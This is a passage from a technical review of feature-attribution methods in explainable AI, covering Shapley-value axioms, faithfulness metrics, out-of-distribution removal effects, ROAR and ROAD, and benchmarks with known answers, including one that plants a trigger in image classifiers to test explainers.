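where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

The proof of uniqueness writes v, apart from the constant v(∅), as a sum of simple functions, each of which equals a fixed amount c when every feature in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. For each function, the dummy axiom gives features outside T nothing, and symmetry and completeness give each feature in T an equal share of c. By additivity, a feature's attribution under v is the sum of its shares. The approval rule is the sum of three such functions, with c = 1 for {1, 2}, c = 1 for {1, 3} and c = −1 for {1, 2, 3}, so condition 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

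All four axioms are about v, and none determines how to get v from a model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with the model f(x1, x2) = x1. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always identical. At the input (1, 1), one can replace absent features with values drawn independently of the present ones, or average over the values they take given the present ones.

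| Treatment of absent features | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace them independently | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Condition on the present features | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

With independent replacement, adding feature 1 raises v by 1/2 in either order, and adding feature 2 never changes it. With conditioning, whichever feature is added first raises v from 1/2 to 1, because knowing its value also gives the other's, so the two features share the credit equally.

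Both attributions satisfy all four axioms. The conditional version doesn't break the dummy axiom, even though the model ignores feature 2, because the axiom applies to v, which depends on feature 2 under conditioning.

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement. They reason that learning what an input does inside a model requires intervening on it, which leaves the other inputs unchanged, however closely they are related in the world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditioning and used independent replacement as an approximation, so on this view the approximation was better than the definition. Others object that independent replacement tests the model on cases that never occur, such as (1, 0) in this example. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland as holding this position for risk management.

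The dispute is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets independent replacement aside, while Sarpong and Commey recommend independent replacement as the default for tree-based models of tabular data. Janzing and colleagues seem right when the question is which inputs a model uses. Conditioning suits the question of how much a feature's value helps someone predict the output.

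Independent replacement and conditioning can give the same results even when features are related. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) considers the same pair of identical features with f = x1 + x2. At (1, 1), both give (1/2, 1/2), even though v({1}) is 3/2 under independent replacement and 2 under conditioning.

Uniqueness also depends on which axioms one accepts. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Lundberg and Lee's three properties do not guarantee uniqueness by themselves. An explainer that always adds the features of x1x2x3 in the same order satisfies all three properties but assigns all the credit to the last feature. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness by adding a symmetry condition.

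Even the four classic axioms leave infinitely many attribution rules for continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi obtain either the single-baseline Shapley value or integrated gradients as the only solution, depending on which further axioms they add. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value gives (170, 46), while integrated gradients gives (180, 36), in proportion to the features' values. *ESENSC* (2026) proposes another attribution with its own axiomatic justification, which takes far less computation than exact Shapley values.

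The uniqueness theorem can't show that Shapley values are the only correct attribution of a model's output, because the model alone does not determine v. But once v is fixed, the theorem rules out a great deal. For instance, anyone who wants all four properties must reject the linear fit's (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) for the approval rule, since these values don't add up to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go too far when they conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

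### Outputs, settings and random seeds

Two people who agree on all five choices can still explain different outputs. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley explanations of one model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to that of no) and its final decision to accept or reject. The sign of a feature's attribution and the choice of most important feature could both change depending on which output was explained.

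Explainers also have settings that users often leave at their defaults or adjust by eye. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), an early systematic study of these settings, tested seven explainers on 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers. In one example, four explainers with three settings each produced twelve different heatmaps for a single prediction. LIME's heatmap changed when it was rerun with a new random seed. The other three explainers' heatmaps changed with the size of the patch that covers the image, the radius of a blur and the number of noisy copies averaged. Some settings caused up to ten times as much variation in measured accuracy as others, but averaging accuracy over the whole dataset hid this sensitivity.

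The number of samples and the random seed affect how precisely LIME or SmoothGrad estimates its target. Their influence should fade as the samples increase, as it did for Krishna and colleagues. Changing the patch size or the blur radius, however, changes the target itself. The seed can also have a lasting effect on Meaningful Perturbation, the explainer that Bansal and colleagues tested with different blurs. It searches step by step for a mask that hides what the classifier relies on, and different random starts can lead to different masks, however long the search runs.

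Bansal and colleagues found that an explainer's settings can also make different models look more alike than they are. They compared heatmaps of an ordinary classifier with those of one trained to resist small changes in the image. As SmoothGrad averaged a larger number of noisy copies of the image, its heatmaps for the ordinary classifier became up to about 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of the resistant one.

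### When a difference is an error

Explainers that calculate different quantities may not contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the explainers make the same choices, and otherwise reflects those choices. Koenen and Wright similarly attribute most disagreement to how explainers measure effects, not to some explanations being worse than others.

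The case of the two identical features supports them. Intervening on feature 2 never changes the output, but learning its value helps predict the output. The attributions (1/2, 0) and (1/4, 1/4) are compatible because they describe different things.

Such disagreements can still carry information about the model. With a zero baseline, occlusion and Gradient × Input give the same attribution for every linear model, so any difference between them proves that the model is not linear. Similarly, occlusion and the Shapley value differ on conditions 2 and 3 of the approval rule because the rule lets either condition substitute for the other.

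Compatibility also doesn't help people who read every attribution as "importance". Sundararajan and Najmi describe a fairness check in which a certain feature must play no role in a decision. An analyst who sees that the feature has a conditional attribution of 1/4 may wrongly conclude that the model uses it, even though the attribution is correct.

An attribution is wrong when it doesn't match its own definition. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, Gradient × Input gives about 0.034 and integrated gradients gives about 0.993. Both values are correct. But if a program meant to calculate integrated gradients used only the gradient at the input, it would return 0.034, which would be an error. Checking the total would reveal the error, because integrated gradients must account for the whole rise in output, 0.993.

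Checking that the attributions add up to the change in the function's output doesn't catch every mistake. For min(x1, x2) at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi report a single-baseline Shapley value of (2.5, −1.5). Their own definition gives (1/2, 1/2), but both pairs add up to 1, the change in output.

When it is unclear whether two explainers differ by design or by mistake, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features. They suggest then comparing the explainers' value functions and baselines, and measuring each one's approximation error against a run with more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement. If two runs of one explainer with identical settings rank the features differently, the method is unstable.

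Explanations that depend on how a network arranges its calculations are harder to classify. Suppose two networks compute x1x2x3, one by multiplying x1 and x2 first and the other by multiplying x2 and x3 first. Splitting credit equally at each multiplication gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) for the first network and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for the second. Both could be defensible as accounts of the steps inside each network, but they can't both be right about how the output depends on the inputs, because the two networks give the same output for every input.

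## Faithfulness and the tests that measure it

An explainer can follow its own definition exactly and still mislead people about a model. Faithfulness, which many researchers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes the model, not the world. If a model denies a loan for a bad reason, a faithful explanation gives that reason. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, counts a claim as faithful when it matches what the model does, even if the model is wrong.

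Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Suppose an image classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the grass and look wrong to most people, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the cow would look right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that someone who sees an odd heatmap can't tell whether the explainer failed or the model is flawed. People's ratings of the same explanation also vary with the task and their cultural background. For these reasons, most researchers measure faithfulness automatically. The review covers 362 publications with automatic metrics for faithfulness and other qualities of explanations, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups.

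Nearly all faithfulness tests use only a model's outputs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests establish self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The objection is strongest when a language model describes its own reasoning, because the description is a claim about internal steps. It is fair to judge an attribution by outputs if it is meant only to show how the output depends on the inputs.

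### Scores based on removing features

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity, which treats an attribution as a prediction. If the input changes from x to x − I, the attribution φ predicts that the output will drop by φ·I, the sum of each feature's attribution times its change. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual drop:

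INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Lower values are better, and 0 is perfect. The average is over random changes I, and the person running the test decides how to draw them. For example, each change could set one feature or a random group of features to baseline, or add noise.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for rationales in 2020, both designed for text. Let s be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, R the rationale, x^R the input with only the features in R, and x^∖R the input without them. Then:

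- sufficiency score = s(x) − s(x^R), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x^∖R), where higher is better.

To score an attribution this way, researchers usually use its k highest-ranked features as the rationale. The table below shows both scores for the approval rule at (1, 1, 1), where 0 means a condition is absent.

| Rationale | Output with only these conditions | Output without them | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness |
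|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rationale {1} gets the best possible comprehensiveness score and the worst possible sufficiency score. Both scores are correct, because the approval depends on condition 1 but condition 1 alone is not enough for approval.

A rationale is strictly sufficient if the prediction stays the same for all values of the other features. A perfect sufficiency score does not guarantee this, because the score is computed from only one set of those values. Suppose a rule approves an application if condition 1 is met and conditions 2 and 3 are either both met or both unmet. At (1, 1, 1), the rationale {1} has a perfect score of 0, because (1, 0, 0) is also approved. But (1, 1, 0) is denied, so {1} is not strictly sufficient.

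### Reading the prediction back from the explanation

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, start from a different requirement, which they call consistency: inputs that receive the same explanation should receive the same prediction. Write e(x) for the explanation of x, and draw x′ from the inputs that occur in practice. The consistency at x is

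m(x) = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)),

and the consistency of the explainer is the average of m(x) over all inputs.

This average is also the accuracy of a decoder, a procedure that guesses the model's prediction from the explanation alone. This decoder guesses at random, choosing each prediction with the probability it has among inputs with that explanation. A decoder that always guesses the most likely prediction does at least as well, but the random one makes at most twice as many errors. The set-up resembles the distinguishability test, except that the decoder guesses the prediction rather than which explainer was used.

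For the approval rule, Shapley values have perfect consistency because they add up to 1 for every approval and 0 for every denial. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its attributions always sum to the output minus a constant. They show that LIME is not. A linear fit over all eight inputs illustrates how consistency can fail, since it gives (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) for every application and the attribution therefore contains no information about the decision. If the eight inputs are equally common, the random decoder is right (3/8)² + (5/8)², or about 53%, of the time, and always guessing "denied" is right 62.5% of the time.

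Consistency is a weak requirement. An explainer that credited every approval entirely to condition 3 would return (0, 0, 1) for approvals and (0, 0, 0) for denials. Anyone could decode the decision perfectly from these explanations, but they would be badly wrong about the model. Consistency is also trivially satisfied when every input gets its own explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency can't be verified from samples unless many inputs share explanations.

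Their second measure, which they call sufficiency, differs from DeYoung and colleagues' score. It is the share of inputs to which the explanation for x applies that get the same prediction as x. This includes inputs that the explainer would have explained differently. For instance, if "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one picture as savannah, every picture with a zebra should get that label.

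In the approval rule, "condition 1 holds" applies to four inputs, three of which are approved. Its sufficiency in this sense is therefore 3/4, although its sufficiency score in the table above is the worst possible. "Conditions 1 and 2 hold" applies to two inputs, both approved, so it gets 1. When every input has some chance of occurring, a rationale gets 1 exactly when it is sufficient in the strict sense. The measure does not work for most attributions, because it is unclear which other applications an attribution such as (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) "applies" to.

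Both measures depend on which inputs occur. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. An explainer that was faithful where its developers tested it may therefore need retesting elsewhere.

### Predicting what the model will do

Explanations in ordinary language have no numbers to compare with a change in output, so researchers often use simulation accuracy, which measures how well an observer can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. A reader who took occlusion's scores of (1, 0, 0) to mean "approve if condition 1 holds" would correctly predict seven of the approval rule's eight outputs, missing only the one for the input (1, 0, 0).

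Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used this measure to test agentic explanation, in which a language model chooses explainers, runs them and puts the results into prose. They trained three programs to play Crafter, a survival game, with different aims: one sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. The explanations answered 41 questions about the programs' decisions. For each explanation, a second language model wrote five hypotheses, each consisting of a change to the state of the game and the action that the program should then take if the explanation was right. The researchers made each change and ran the program. The score is

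simulation accuracy = (number of correctly predicted actions) / 5.

A dashboard of raw explainer outputs scored 0.20 on simulation accuracy. A language model without a structured procedure scored only 0.14, although its answers were rated far more fluent (0.99 against the dashboard's 0.26). Kim and colleagues' system, which scored 0.46, splits a draft explanation into claims, tests doubtful ones by running the program on altered states, and drops those that fail. Replacing these tests with a general instruction to reflect on the draft lowered the score to 0.18, so the improvement came from checking claims against the program and not from rewriting.

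The score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. The hypotheses come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues also found that familiar tabular datasets can be misleading tests. The language model may predict the outcome from general knowledge of the task, and such a prediction is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the particular model being explained.

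*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that explain their own answers. Five other models read the explanation and predict the model's answer to an altered question. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five are wrong. Random variation in the explained model's answers doesn't account for most of the failures, since an observer who knew its most common answers would have done significantly better than the five predictors.

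### How the choice of removals reverses a ranking

Infidelity seems to be an objective way to choose among the approval rule's attributions. The next table compares each attribution's predicted drop with the actual drop for every set of conditions the test could remove from (1, 1, 1).

| Conditions removed | Actual drop | Occlusion | Shapley value | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
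| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/4 |

If the test removes one condition at a time, only the first three rows count. Occlusion makes no errors. The Shapley value's squared errors are 1/9, 1/36 and 1/36, with a mean of 1/18, and the linear fit's are all 1/16. If the test removes each of the seven sets equally often, occlusion makes one large error, on {2, 3}. Its infidelity becomes 1/7, compared with 2/21 for the Shapley value and 1/14 for the linear fit.

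| How the test removes conditions | Occlusion | Shapley value | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| Each of the seven sets equally often | 0.143 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| The same, but all three together four times as often as any other set | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.069 |

The order of the explainers reverses completely between the first two rows, and the Shapley value comes first in the third. Each explainer can therefore come first, even though the model, input, attributions and formula are the same in all three rows.

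Each winning method computes something close to what its test measures. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one condition, which is exactly what the first test checks. The linear fit minimises squared error over all eight inputs, weighted equally. It also happens to match the rule at (1, 1, 1), so it has the lowest possible infidelity when the seven sets are equally common.

Yeh and colleagues prove this kind of match in general. Occlusion is optimal when the test removes one feature at a time, the plain gradient is optimal when it changes one feature at a time by a very small amount, and the Shapley value is optimal when it removes sets of features with a particular weighting. That weighting in effect puts infinite weight on removing every feature, which forces the attributions to add up to the total change in output.

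Yeh and colleagues present these results as a strength, because one measure unifies many explainers and can generate new ones. But the results also show a problem with comparing explainers. A test can favour the explainer whose construction it resembles, so a good score may show little more than that both use the same set of removals. The same caution applies to the Crafter experiment, where the winning system and the test both checked claims by altering the state of the game. Claims that survive such checks are true of the program, but a different kind of test might have shown a smaller lead.

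An explainer can also optimize the score directly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, searched for the rationales with the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness on six text datasets. Their search beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. In a comparison that included LIME and integrated gradients, it was also the only method that consistently did better than trying rationales at random. These results show that the search finds high-scoring rationales, but those rationales are better explanations only if the score captures what users want to know.

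### Is faithfulness one thing?

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders for some model output. They use a single model with four yes-or-no features to prove that infidelity, the sufficiency score and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent to one another.

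The model's score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two features present, the score is 1 for {1, 2}, 7 for {2, 3}, 6 for {3, 4} and 5 for {1, 4}. Infidelity here covers removing one feature at a time, and the other two measures use each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
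|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | {1, 2} | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | {2, 3} | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The model isn't strange, either, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

To locate such differences, Shanklin and colleagues write faithfulness measures in a common form, the faithfulness functional:

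Faith(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here, ν determines which altered inputs the test compares with the original, ℓ scores the model's response to each comparison, and 𝒜 combines the scores into one number. Eight existing measures can be rewritten in this form without changing how they rank explanations. Five of them appear below.

| Measure | Inputs compared with the original (ν) | What counts in the explanation's favour (ℓ) | Combination (𝒜) |
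|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Predicted and actual drops are close | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of n features replaced | Larger attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large drop | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs with more and more of the top-ranked features altered | Large drops | Mean |
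| Sufficiency score | The rationale alone | A small drop | One comparison |

The reversal on the approval rule comes from ν alone, because ℓ and 𝒜 stayed the same. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve also differ only in ν.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures of faithfulness might conflict. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, specify the same general idea differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue that the conflicts mostly come from specifying the same idea differently, and that faithfulness is a single but incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model.

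They mainly argue that only a definite claim can be accurate, and that an explanation alone doesn't specify one. The rationale {1} might mean that the approval depends on condition 1, which is true, or that condition 1 is enough for approval, which is false. An attribution might predict changes in output, rank the features, or only identify the most important ones. Which claim is meant has to depend on what users need the explanation for, as Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants.

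This seems right for the measures in the table. However, the agreement on the general idea partly reflects the choice to include only measures that judge an unchanged model by its scores on chosen inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would disagree with the general idea itself, so no choice of ν, ℓ and 𝒜 would satisfy them.

### The case that the metrics are unreliable

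Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) draw a harsher conclusion from the conflicts. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, they conclude that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They tested four metrics on decision trees, whose reasoning anyone can follow. Each explanation listed the pixels that the tree had checked to reach its prediction, so the researchers considered it perfectly faithful and expected the metrics to give it a perfect score.

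They used two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one with a black background and one with textured backgrounds. The metrics replace pixels, often with black, which makes the altered images far stranger in the textured set. In the results below, "faithfulness estimate" is similar to faithfulness correlation but alters one region at a time, and "region perturbation" is the area over the perturbation curve.

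| Metric | Perfect score, according to the study | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

The falling scores are good evidence that unusual inputs can ruin a metric, although region perturbation barely changed. The failure to reach perfect scores is weaker evidence. The study took the size of each pixel's importance from the tree's impurity criterion, which reflects how well a split separates the training examples, whereas infidelity tests how much the output changes when the pixel changes. Region perturbation is an average drop in output, which need not equal 1. Even a correct attribution can have positive infidelity. For the approval rule, for example, no attribution can score below 1/14 when the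 seven sets are equally common.

Earlier checks did not require a known explanation. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with one another, and that one metric often ranks lowest the explainer that another ranks highest. They also found that some metrics depend strongly on undocumented settings. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics against a list of conditions that a good metric should meet. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the best was Pixel Flipping, which alters pixels in order of importance, but even it did not fully meet the conditions. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), on health care, therefore left existing fidelity metrics out of its recommended procedure until someone validates better ones.

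Metrics for explanations in ordinary language also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no faithfulness metrics to explanations by four language models on a set of common-sense questions. The two metrics' results differed in 48% of cases on average, about as often as two independent coin tosses would.

A more favourable result comes from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), which introduced a measure called diagnosticity. If explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, the diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that F also ranks u higher:

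D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v).

Nobody knows how explanations of a real model truly rank by faithfulness, so the study used random explanations as the less faithful ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the other metrics. These two can evidently tell a real explanation from a random one, but that is much easier than choosing between LIME and SHAP.

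The two views are compatible. The reversal on the approval rule involves no measurement error, so better measurement could not remove every conflict. The results on textured backgrounds show that metrics can also fail to measure what their designers intended. Shanklin and colleagues accept this, but point out that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing for a given use.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

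All eight inputs to the approval rule are ordinary applications, but a photograph with half its pixels blacked out, or a sentence with most of its words missing, may be unlike anything in a model's training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Explainers that remove features create them, and so do most tests of faithfulness.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised the best-known objection, that when removing features lowers a model's accuracy, the cause could be the lost information or the strangeness of the altered input. Hase and colleagues think this objection is incomplete because, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop.

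They argue instead that the response reflects things nobody expects an explanation to describe. Suppose a model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an explainer removes a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that symbol. Because the symbol never appears in training, this output depends largely on the model's random starting values and the designer's settings. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, but this one would partly reflect the random seed. A faithfulness score that relies on the same replacement has the same fault.

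In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. An explainer that relied on this response would wrongly treat the irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour.

Sridhar and colleagues measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after the random removal of features:

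bias = Σ q(c) log(q(c)/p(c)),

where p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, q(c) is the share after removal, and the sum runs over all classes. If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.53 bits. If the shares stay the same, it is 0.

### Repairs and their side effects

One kind of repair replaces the missing features with something more realistic than black pixels or a mask symbol. This can work well, but the replacement may introduce its own artefacts. Another kind changes the model's design so that it can ignore missing features, which requires access to the model's internals.

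Hase and colleagues instead train the model on incomplete inputs. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. This is a good solution for someone about to train a model, but it can't help explain one already in use.

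Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the model itself unchanged. Their method, MCal, takes the model's class scores z and returns Wz + b, with the matrix W and the vector b chosen so that predictions on masked inputs match those on intact ones. It reduced missingness bias on medical images, text and tables, and was often competitive with retraining. However, the explanation then describes the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use. MCal also pushes predictions on masked inputs toward the original prediction even when the missing features were the real evidence for it, so it could hide some of the dependence that an explainer is meant to find.

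*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to fix the tests themselves. The tester removes each example's highest-ranked features from both the training and the test data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. The new model has been trained on inputs with gaps, so a large fall in accuracy should mean that the explainer found important information.

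However, ROAR no longer tests the model that the explainer explained. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only one, the retrained model can switch to the other. Accuracy then stays high, and the explainer gets a bad score even though its explanation was right. According to the study, accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

Under ROAR, many popular explainers surprisingly did no better than random rankings. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced this on three image datasets and blamed negative attributions. A feature that counts against the predicted class can still carry a lot of information about the right answer. Removing the features with the highest attributions first leaves the negatively attributed ones for the retrained model to learn from.

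Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. They also adjust only the final layer of the original model instead of training a new one. This keeps the model closer to the original and is about 100 times faster. With these changes, integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on all three datasets.

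They regard this as support for the new test because theory had led them to expect that order. But they expected integrated gradients to do better because it has an explicit baseline, and the test used the same baseline to remove features, so it may again have favored the method it resembles. This concern applies less to a later result on Swin Transformer, a larger image model, where integrated gradients did hardly better than a random ranking even though it still shared the test's baseline.

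Retraining has another weakness, which *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises from the research that introduced a successor test called ROAD: the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If an explainer always marks the outline of a bird, the new model can identify the class from the bird-shaped hole. ROAD avoids retraining and fills the holes with noisy estimates of the missing pixels. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD because simple deletion creates artefacts and ROAR requires a lot of computation.

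However, both tests reward blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of randomly removing half of each bird photograph. Removing scattered single pixels left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing one rectangle left it 28% accurate, because neighbouring pixels could no longer fill in for the missing ones. By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle looks like a far better explanation, although neither pattern contains any information about the model.

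They then blurred the heatmaps of real explainers. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model. Yet one form of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets and the ROAD score in 78, although some improvements were small. How blurry a heatmap looks depends partly on the explainer, so an explainer may score well on such tests because of its characteristic mark rather than because it is right about the model.

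## Testing explanations against a known answer

ROAR and ROAD can give a high score to a blurred heatmap because neither test has a correct explanation to compare it with. Some researchers avoid this problem by building a model whose workings they know, running explainers on it, and measuring how far each explanation is from the answer they built in. Because they fully understand the model, any error in an explanation must come from the explainer.

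### Additive models with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, worked with models that add up separate parts, called effects:

F(x) = f1(x) + f2(x) + ... + fm(x),

where each effect uses only some of the features. An effect can be as complicated as its designer likes, but its contribution to the output is simply its value. For F(x) = x1² + 3x2 at (2, 1), the contributions are 4 and 3, so the correct attribution is (4, 3).

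When an effect uses several features, the individual features have no separate planted answers. The comparison then groups all effects that share features and checks only the total for each group. In the approval rule, all three conditions fall into one group, so every attribution that adds up to 1 matches the planted answer, even (0, 0, 1). To flag such uninformative matches, Carmichael and Scheirer report a second score for how well the features of the matched effects overlap. If the rule counts as a single effect of three conditions, this score is 1/3, where the maximum is 1.

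One study tested explainers on 2,000 random formulas and on additive models trained on real data. On the formulas, errors grew with the number of features and interactions. SHAP came closest to the known answers, but the comparison was uneven because SHAP could explain 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%.

The table shows some of the results on real data. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that conditions on the present features. MAPLE fits a linear function near the input. It uses a forest of decision trees to determine which training examples count as similar. The error is the cosine distance between the true and the reported contributions, which is 0 when they are proportional and 1 when they are at right angles.

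| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, sum of curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.001 | not tested | 0.062 | 0.274 |
| Handwritten digits, image network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 |

SHAP's errors are tiny largely because of how the right answer is defined. If each effect uses one feature and absent features are replaced independently, the Shapley value of feature i is fi(xi) minus the average of fi over the data. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing, which leaves fi(xi), the planted answer. Exact Shapley values would therefore have no error, and SHAP's score measures only how accurately the program estimates them.

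LIME estimates how the output changes near the input, which can differ from the planted contribution. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, a linear fit close to the input has a slope of about 2, so the comparison treats LIME's answer as 2 when the planted contribution is 1, even though the slope correctly describes the change near x = 1. SHAPR also aims at something other than the planted answer, because it shares credit among related features. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that it did worse than SHAP.

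Some of the errors are harder to excuse. One network that predicted Boston house prices relied on a variable based on the proportion of Black residents in a town. SHAP tracked the variable's effect closely, but MAPLE failed to detect it. Carmichael and Scheirer claim that their test bed can expose a poor explainer, but not that it can prove an explainer faithful for every model. It can expose a poor explainer only if that explainer is meant to report contributions.

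### A planted trigger

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, built a known answer into the training data. They added a trigger pattern to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained network classified ordinary images normally, but it assigned the chosen class to images with the trigger in up to 100% of cases. A good explanation of such a prediction should highlight the trigger.

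To test an explainer, Yang and colleagues replace the pixels it ranks highest with the same pixels from the original image. If these pixels cover the trigger, the network should return to its original answer. The attack success rate is the share of images that the network still assigns to the chosen class, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among those the explainer ranked highest. A partly repaired image mixes two nearly identical images, so it is much less strange than a photograph with blacked-out patches, though Yang and colleagues accept that some strangeness remains.

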